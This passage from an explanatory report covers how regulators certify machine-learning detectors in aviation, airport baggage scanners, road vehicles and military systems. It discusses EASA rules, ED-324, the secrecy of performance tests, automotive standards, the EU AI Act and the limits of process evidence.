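A monitor can't replace this work because, as Cima and colleagues argue, even a perfect one would only show that the detector had failed, without making it find the other aircraft.

The published version omits the sections on how the network's error rate feeds into the tracking software, how separate faults could combine, and which assurance level each part should have, because Daedalean considers them confidential. Outsiders can therefore see how serious each failure would be, but not how the company would show that each one is rare enough. The study was a research project and did not result in any approval. It also did not settle what happens when a company retrains a network after certification.

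The evidence EASA accepts deals well with reused test data, undocumented labelling and changes introduced when developers convert a network. Judgement is still needed to decide whether the list of operating conditions is complete and whether the developers have looked for weak regions in the right places.

### Europe's unfinished rules and the missed date for ED-324

None of this is binding yet. EASA says the second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, provides usable objectives for Levels 1 and 2 but is not definitive guidance, although EASA can apply the objectives to individual projects. EASA has also published the final report of a separate two-year research project in which Airbus Protect and two other French organisations looked for concrete ways to comply with learning assurance.

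On 10 November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). EASA says they respond to the EU's AI Act and should maintain the current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* explains that this proposal is a general framework, which a second one, planned for 2026, would write into the rules for each area of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them or issued the second proposal.

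EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. It adds Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent, and techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

The aviation industry is writing its own standard for ML components, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International has worked on the subject since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft to public comment in August 2025. Slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027.

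The United States is no further ahead. An American research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. For now, applicants must negotiate much of the required evidence with the authority for each project.

### Secret tests for airport scanners

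Authorities approve baggage scanners mainly on the basis of a performance test. In the United States, the government's Transportation Security Laboratory tests scanners on bags with and without threats. In Europe, national laboratories do this under a common process that ECAC coordinates. The authorities keep the exact threats, quantities and required detection rates secret.

Secrecy makes things harder for smugglers, and it also limits how far developers can tune a detector to the test. Hoeffding's inequality gives an idea of how much. Suppose a developer submits ten versions one after another, and the laboratory tests each on the same 2,000 images and reports only "pass" or "fail". The second version can depend on one earlier answer, the third on two, and so on. Whatever the developer's strategy, the ten versions come from at most

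1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023

possible detectors. The 95% margin of error for that many is about 5.2 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for a single detector. If the laboratory reported exact scores instead, each answer could have 2,001 values. The number of possible detectors would rise to about 5 × 10<sup>29</sup> and the margin to about 13 points. These are worst cases, and real developers would gain less, but they show that withholding the score is a real protection. The protection weakens if developers receive detailed feedback in preliminary tests.

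The same secrecy prevents outsiders from judging the result. Europe's public list of approved prohibited-item software identifies each product exactly, but not its miss rate, the number of different weapons in the test or how narrowly it passed. An independent researcher therefore can't tell whether an approval supports a miss rate of 1% or 20%. This matters most for alarm-only screening, which has no operator to catch a miss.

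Inspectors with security clearance can still test checkpoints. In covert tests by the US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, undercover staff got mock weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, which the public learned only when the results leaked to the press in 2015. The attempts tested officers, procedures and equipment together, so they don't measure any scanner's software, but they show that a checkpoint can fail badly with approved equipment in place. The laboratories could probably publish the number of separate threat objects and independent trials without helping a smuggler.

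Laboratory certification measures misses and false alarms directly, and it works without anyone understanding the network. It doesn't show how well the detector will handle passengers' own luggage, a new kind of weapon or an opponent who has obtained a scanner. Authorities have to judge those risks separately or measure them at airports.

### Road standards and the choice between approval and recall

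The older car safety standard ISO 26262 concerns parts that malfunction. The crash in Tempe and Waymo's school-bus violations belong to a different category, because the software did what its developers had built it to do. Three newer documents cover such cases:

| Document | Main subject | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that arise although nothing has broken | That the risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptably low |
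| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI components in road vehicles | That data, training, testing and monitoring support the component's safety requirements |
| UL 4600 (first edition 2020) | Whole autonomous products | That a complete safety case stands up to independent assessment |

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Once somebody has listed a camera blinded by low sun as a hazard, for example, engineers can test for it. Hazardous scenarios that nobody has listed are more difficult, and engineers look for them mainly through long periods of driving, simulation and analysis. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the older standards to ML, and Paterson and colleagues report that AMLAS contributed to it. UL 4600 lists many things that a safety case should consider, and requires developers to define measurements that would show, once the product is in use, that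 a claim in the case was false.

None of the three documents sets a maximum miss rate for pedestrians. Developers propose and justify their own limits. The documents are useful for exposing missing scenarios and unsupported claims, but someone else has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

In the European Union, a national approval authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale. For fully automated driving, a 2022 EU regulation requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, an assessment of the system's design, tests on tracks and roads, and reports from use. The regulation sets an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 1,000 cars running day and night for almost three and a half years. The authority therefore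 has to rely heavily on audits, simulation and selected scenarios.

The United States has no such approval. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which contain no general test of how well an automated driving system perceives and decides. NHTSA can investigate a vehicle once it is on the road and demand a recall. States may add conditions; California requires permits for driverless cars and suspended Cruise's in October 2023 after the collision in San Francisco.

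Self-certification lets regulators learn from real roads, and the evidence about Waymo's crash rate is much better than any approval test could have supplied. But the public bears the risk while that evidence accumulates, and a recall starts only when somebody notices a defect. Approval before sale lets an independent assessor reject a weak safety case. It might not have caught the school-bus defect, which arrived in a later software release. European rules require manufacturers to assess whether an update affects the approval, but a developer who believes a change is harmless may assess it wrongly.

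### Test rules in the US and British armed forces

Armed forces face the same technical difficulties, but they also face an opponent and have fewer outside reviewers. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued DoD Manual 5000.101 on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which applies to programmes that its operational test office oversees. In operational testing, the people who will use a system try it in realistic conditions, including against a simulated enemy. The manual requires programmes to plan tests of the complete system, including its operators, and to keep evaluating it as the software and conditions of use change.

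Two guidebooks from February 2025, one on AI-enabled systems and one on autonomous systems, cover developmental testing, an earlier stage in which engineers look for faults while they can still change the design. They recommend testing the data, the model and the integrated system in turn. The guidebooks are advisory, so a programme manager can depart from them.

Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and projects must assess their ethical risks, document their data and models, and test and monitor their systems. Greater risks need approval from more senior people, up to ministers. Existing military safety rules, including the requirement for safety cases, still apply. Paterson and colleagues mention that AMLAS has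 also informed guidance from the ministry's research laboratory.

These documents address changing conditions, the role of operators and the need to retest after an update. They set no general limit on how often a target recogniser may mistake a bus for a tank. Each programme sets its own limit, and commanders decide whether the measured performance is good enough for a particular mission. The results are often secret, so people outside government can seldom examine either decision.

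The National Academies' 2023 study of AI testing in the US Air Force found that the service had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems. It recommended giving a senior leader the authority to build one, and testing systems throughout their lives instead of once before delivery. The Pentagon's later manual and guidebooks describe part of the missing process, but people still have to carry it out.

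In May 2025, five months after the manual appeared, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the operational test office from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The individual services still run their own operational tests, but the office exists to give Congress and the defence secretary a judgement independent of the service buying the weapon. With half the staff, it can examine fewer test plans or examine them less closely, just as ML components make those plans harder to assess.

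### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act therefore doesn't apply to a target recogniser built only for an army, however dangerous its errors. If a company also sells the same recogniser for a civilian purpose, the exclusion doesn't cover that use.

The Act requires risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy and robustness for civilian systems that it classifies as high-risk. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

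Most of the EU AI Act's requirements will apply to aircraft, cars and airport scanners only indirectly. The Act leaves these products under their existing safety laws, but EU lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws. EASA's 2025 proposal is the first result for aviation. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but sets no figure, so the authority for each sector still has to decide what that means for a detector.

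### Does process evidence show safety or only effort?

Much of this evidence records how the development team worked, including plans, reviews, training for the people who label images, and logs of decisions. Critics object that a team can complete all of it and still produce a detector that misses guns. The best-known warning comes from a conventional aircraft without ML. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft type had a recently completed safety case, which led people to believe that somebody had dealt with the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that those who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, and that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

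Regulators argue that no practical test can show that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, so an authority that requires such a low rate needs other evidence for it. EASA adds that an ML model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". For example, a perfect test score means little if the test images were also in the training set, and only a record of how the developers handled the data can rule that out. Regulators require performance tests as well as these records. EASA also wants the effort to be proportionate, so a software tool may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output.

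Certifiers have reason to ask for process evidence on machine-learning components, but not to trust it as much as the equivalent for conventional software. DO-178C is trusted because of decades of safe flights, and learning assurance has no such record yet. The weight given to process evidence should therefore depend on what a test can show. For a baggage scanner, a few thousand independent trials can establish a useful limit on the miss rate, so process evidence should not replace them. For an autonomous aircraft whose undetected failure could be catastrophic, a test of the required size is impossible. An authority that approves it will be relying on process evidence that nobody has yet been able to compare with results in service.
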